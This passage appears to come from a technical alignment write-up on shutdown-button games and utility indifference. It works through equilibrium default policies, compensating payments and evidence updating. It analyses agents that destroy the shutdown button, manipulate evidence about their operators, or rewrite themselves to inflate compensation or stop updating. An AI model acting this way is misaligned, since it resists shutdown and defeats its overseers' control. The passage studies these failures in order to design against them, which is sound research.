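If the button isn't pressed, the agent scores one point per paperclip. If it is pressed, the agent scores 10 if it shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and nothing otherwise. If the agent plans to shut down, nobody presses the button, so making ten paperclips looks better. If it plans to make ten, people press the button, so shutting down looks better. The solution is to do each with probability 1/2. The probability of a press is then also 1/2, and both plans have a value of 5.

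Taylor and Olah use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a solution always exists. For each d, call a distribution a best reply to d if it has the highest value when the press has probability P_d(b). With finitely many options, the set of best replies to d is never empty and contains every mixture of its members. The map from d to this set also has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of distributions approaches d and their best replies approach d′, then d′ is a best reply to d. The theorem then implies that some d is a best reply to itself, and such a d is a solution.

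### Ten steps and eight paperclips

Taylor and Olah also describe a ten-step game. On each step, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. A person presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see whether the button is down. If nobody ever presses it, the agent scores one point per paperclip. Otherwise it scores one point for each step on which it shuts down or is already off.

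Let p be the probability that someone presses the button on step 8. An agent that makes n paperclips and then shuts down, where n is at most 8, gets n if nobody presses the button and 10 − n, the number of steps it spends off, if someone does. Its value is therefore n(1 − p) + (10 − n)p. An agent that plans to make nine or ten paperclips can still shut down when it sees the press, which leaves it off for two steps.

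| Plan | Score without a press | Score with a press on step 8 | Value | Value at p = 5/9 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 10p | 5.56 | 0 |
| Make seven, then shut down | 7 | 3 | 7 − 4p | 4.78 | 7 |
| Make eight, then shut down | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6p | 4.67 | 2 |
| Make nine, stopping if pressed | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7p | 5.11 | 2 |
| Make ten, stopping if pressed | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8p | 5.56 | 2 |
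| Destroy the button, then make nine, stopping if pressed | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7p | 5.11 | 9 |

We can find the solution in four steps:

1. If p is below 5/9, making ten is best. But an agent that always tries to make ten causes a press every time, so p would be 1.
2. If p is above 5/9, shutting down at once is best. But then nobody presses the button, so p would be 0.
3. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two plans, which requires 10p = 10 − 8p, or p = 5/9.
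4. Only trying to make ten leads to a press, so the agent does this with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9.

The objective is then 10 × 5/9 = 50/9, or about 5.56. No other plan does better at this p, including plans that waste a step by pressing the button early.

The original post proposed a different solution, in which the agent makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half. This makes p equal to 1/2 and has a value of 5, which the post took to be the best possible. But a comment pointed out that the agent could make eight, look at the button, and make two more if nobody had pressed it. This is worth 6 at p = 1/2, so the proposed mixture isn't a solution. The discussion then arrived at 5/9 and 4/9, and the table confirms its algebra.

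The agent's actual average score is much lower than its objective. When it tries to make ten paperclips, the person presses the button after the eighth and the agent scores 2. When it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it scores 0. Its average is therefore 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 0 = 10/9, or about 1.11. It could have scored 7 without touching the button by stopping at seven paperclips.

The gap arises because the objective scores each plan in cases that the other plan produces. Shutting down at once scores 10 in the 5/9 of cases with a press, but that plan never leads to a press. Trying to make ten also scores 10 in the 4/9 of cases without a press, although that plan always leads to one.

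### How much an equilibrium can cost

*Games for factoring out variables* puts these methods in a common framework, where one act determines the event and another determines what the agent gets from it. An ordinary agent uses the same act for both. A default policy fixes the distribution of the first act and lets the agent choose the second. Taylor and Olah's solutions are the symmetric Nash equilibria of a game in which two players each choose one of the acts. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in a symmetric one, both players use the same strategy.

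The restriction to changing one strategy at a time is important because without it the agent could have a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent could instead choose whichever distribution scored best when used for both acts, it would destroy the button in the ten-step game, since that could score 9, compared with at most 7 for any policy that left the button alone.

The same post shows that both default policies and equilibria can lose any amount of true expected utility. In a simplified version of its example, a guard always goes to whichever of two doors the agent chooses. The agent's utility is −100 if it meets the guard, 101 if it leaves by an unguarded door, and −1 if it stays put. An agent that ignores its influence on the guard chooses each door with probability 1/2. Its objective is 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.5, but it meets the guard every time and gets −100. If a default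 policy makes the guard more likely to be at the left door, the agent goes right and meets the guard there.

The agent is ignoring its effect on the event, as its designers asked. This does little harm when the event depends only weakly on the choice between good acts. Working and delegating lead to a press equally often, so working has an objective of 8 at the equilibrium for the four acts, equal to its true expected value. Ignoring the effect does a lot of harm when the event responds directly to the act, as with the guard and the eighth paperclip.

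### Why the right probability isn't enough

Fixing the weight on a press doesn't determine what the agent expects to happen with or without one. An agent might give "not pressed" a weight of 0.8 whatever it does, but still find the average u by conditioning on no press. The lottery device leaves the button unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the device at 0.8 × 100 = 80 and working at 0.8 × 10 = 8.

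| Act | Weight fixed, outcomes conditioned on the event | Weight fixed, event set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the button | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Build the lottery device | 80 | 0.8 |
| Delegate | 4.8 | 4.8 |

For disabling the button, the first column takes v after a press to be zero, since conditioning on an impossible press gives no answer.

Using an equilibrium weight doesn't help either. Building the device raises the probability of a press to 0.99, so the device's value falls to 0.01 × 100 = 1. But at that weight, working is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Building the device is therefore a solution, and it is the only one.

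A comment on *Double indifference is better indifference* gives an example in which both cases count. An agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each number equally likely, and then decides whether to press a button. It should make paperclips if the button is up and staples if it is down, and it can make one of either per unit. It gives the two cases equal weight but conditions on the button's position to predict its resources.

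The agent maximizes this objective by pressing the button only when it has 10 units. Its average output is then 5 with the button up and 10 with it down, so its objective is 7.5. Its true average output is 5.5, as it would be under any rule for pressing the button. The comment recommends intervening on the button instead. The distribution of resources is then the same whether the button is up or down, so the objective is 5.5 and the agent gains nothing by making its presses depend on its resources.

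### Updating the weight on evidence

A constant weight can't reflect signs that the button is about to be pressed. One proposal in the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* is to recalculate the weight at every step. The agent uses everything it has observed and done so far, but averages over its possible next acts as if each were equally likely. The weight therefore reflects the agent's past influence on the button, but not the influence of the act it is considering.

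Such an agent would start watching the button as soon as it had done something that might lead to a press, though it might not have expected to. A reply points out that the next act alone doesn't determine the probability of a press, because people may respond to what the agent does later. So the agent must assume a policy for the rest of the game. It could assume its own equilibrium policy and still update on evidence.

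The main concern in the reply is that the agent may not want to keep updating. Before the evidence arrives, the agent treats the press as an independent event with its current probability. It therefore sees no benefit in letting later evidence change the weight, and may rewrite itself to keep the weight constant.

The earlier game, in which a coin toss reveals whether someone will press the button, illustrates this. An agent that updates after the toss follows the coin and earns 2.5 on average. But before the toss, it gives a press a weight of 1/2 however the coin lands, so it values following the coin at only 1.25 and always making a paperclip at 1.5. The agent would accept a loss of up to 0.25 to turn itself into one that always makes a paperclip, although this would lower its true average from 2.5 to 1.5.

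The designers can remove this motive by including the connection between coin and button in the agent's plans from the start. Following the coin is then worth 2.5 in advance, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. This is safe because the agent can't influence the coin. Similarly, a visitor's adult appearance doubles the odds that one of the rare staff checks would find an adult, and the concert robot can plan for this because it can't control how visitors look.

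The same repair is dangerous when the agent can influence the evidence, such as its operators' movements, because the agent may gain by doing so. If it ignores the connection between the evidence and the press when it plans, it may again prefer to stop itself from updating. Designers can therefore let the weight depend on a coin toss or a lightning strike, but with the operators' behaviour they have to choose between an agent that may manipulate the evidence and one that may rewrite itself.

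### Rewriting the estimates

An agent with a compensating payment has another reason to rewrite itself. *Double indifference is better indifference* explains that the payment depends on the agent's own estimates of u and v, so an agent that expects its utility function to change can gain by altering how it makes those estimates. For example, the agent that works expects a payment of 10 after a press. If it could make itself estimate u at 1,000 when the payment was made, working would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 by its present estimates. It wouldn't distort its estimates completely, because it would still need them for later decisions.

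The post proposes a second layer of compensation, paid when the agent changes its method of estimation. This payment cancels what the agent expects to receive from later compensating payments and replaces it with the amount that its present method would assign. The agent can then adopt a more accurate method, but gains nothing by adopting one that merely inflates the payments. If the agent, using its present method, expects every later method to agree with that method on average, the original payment is enough.
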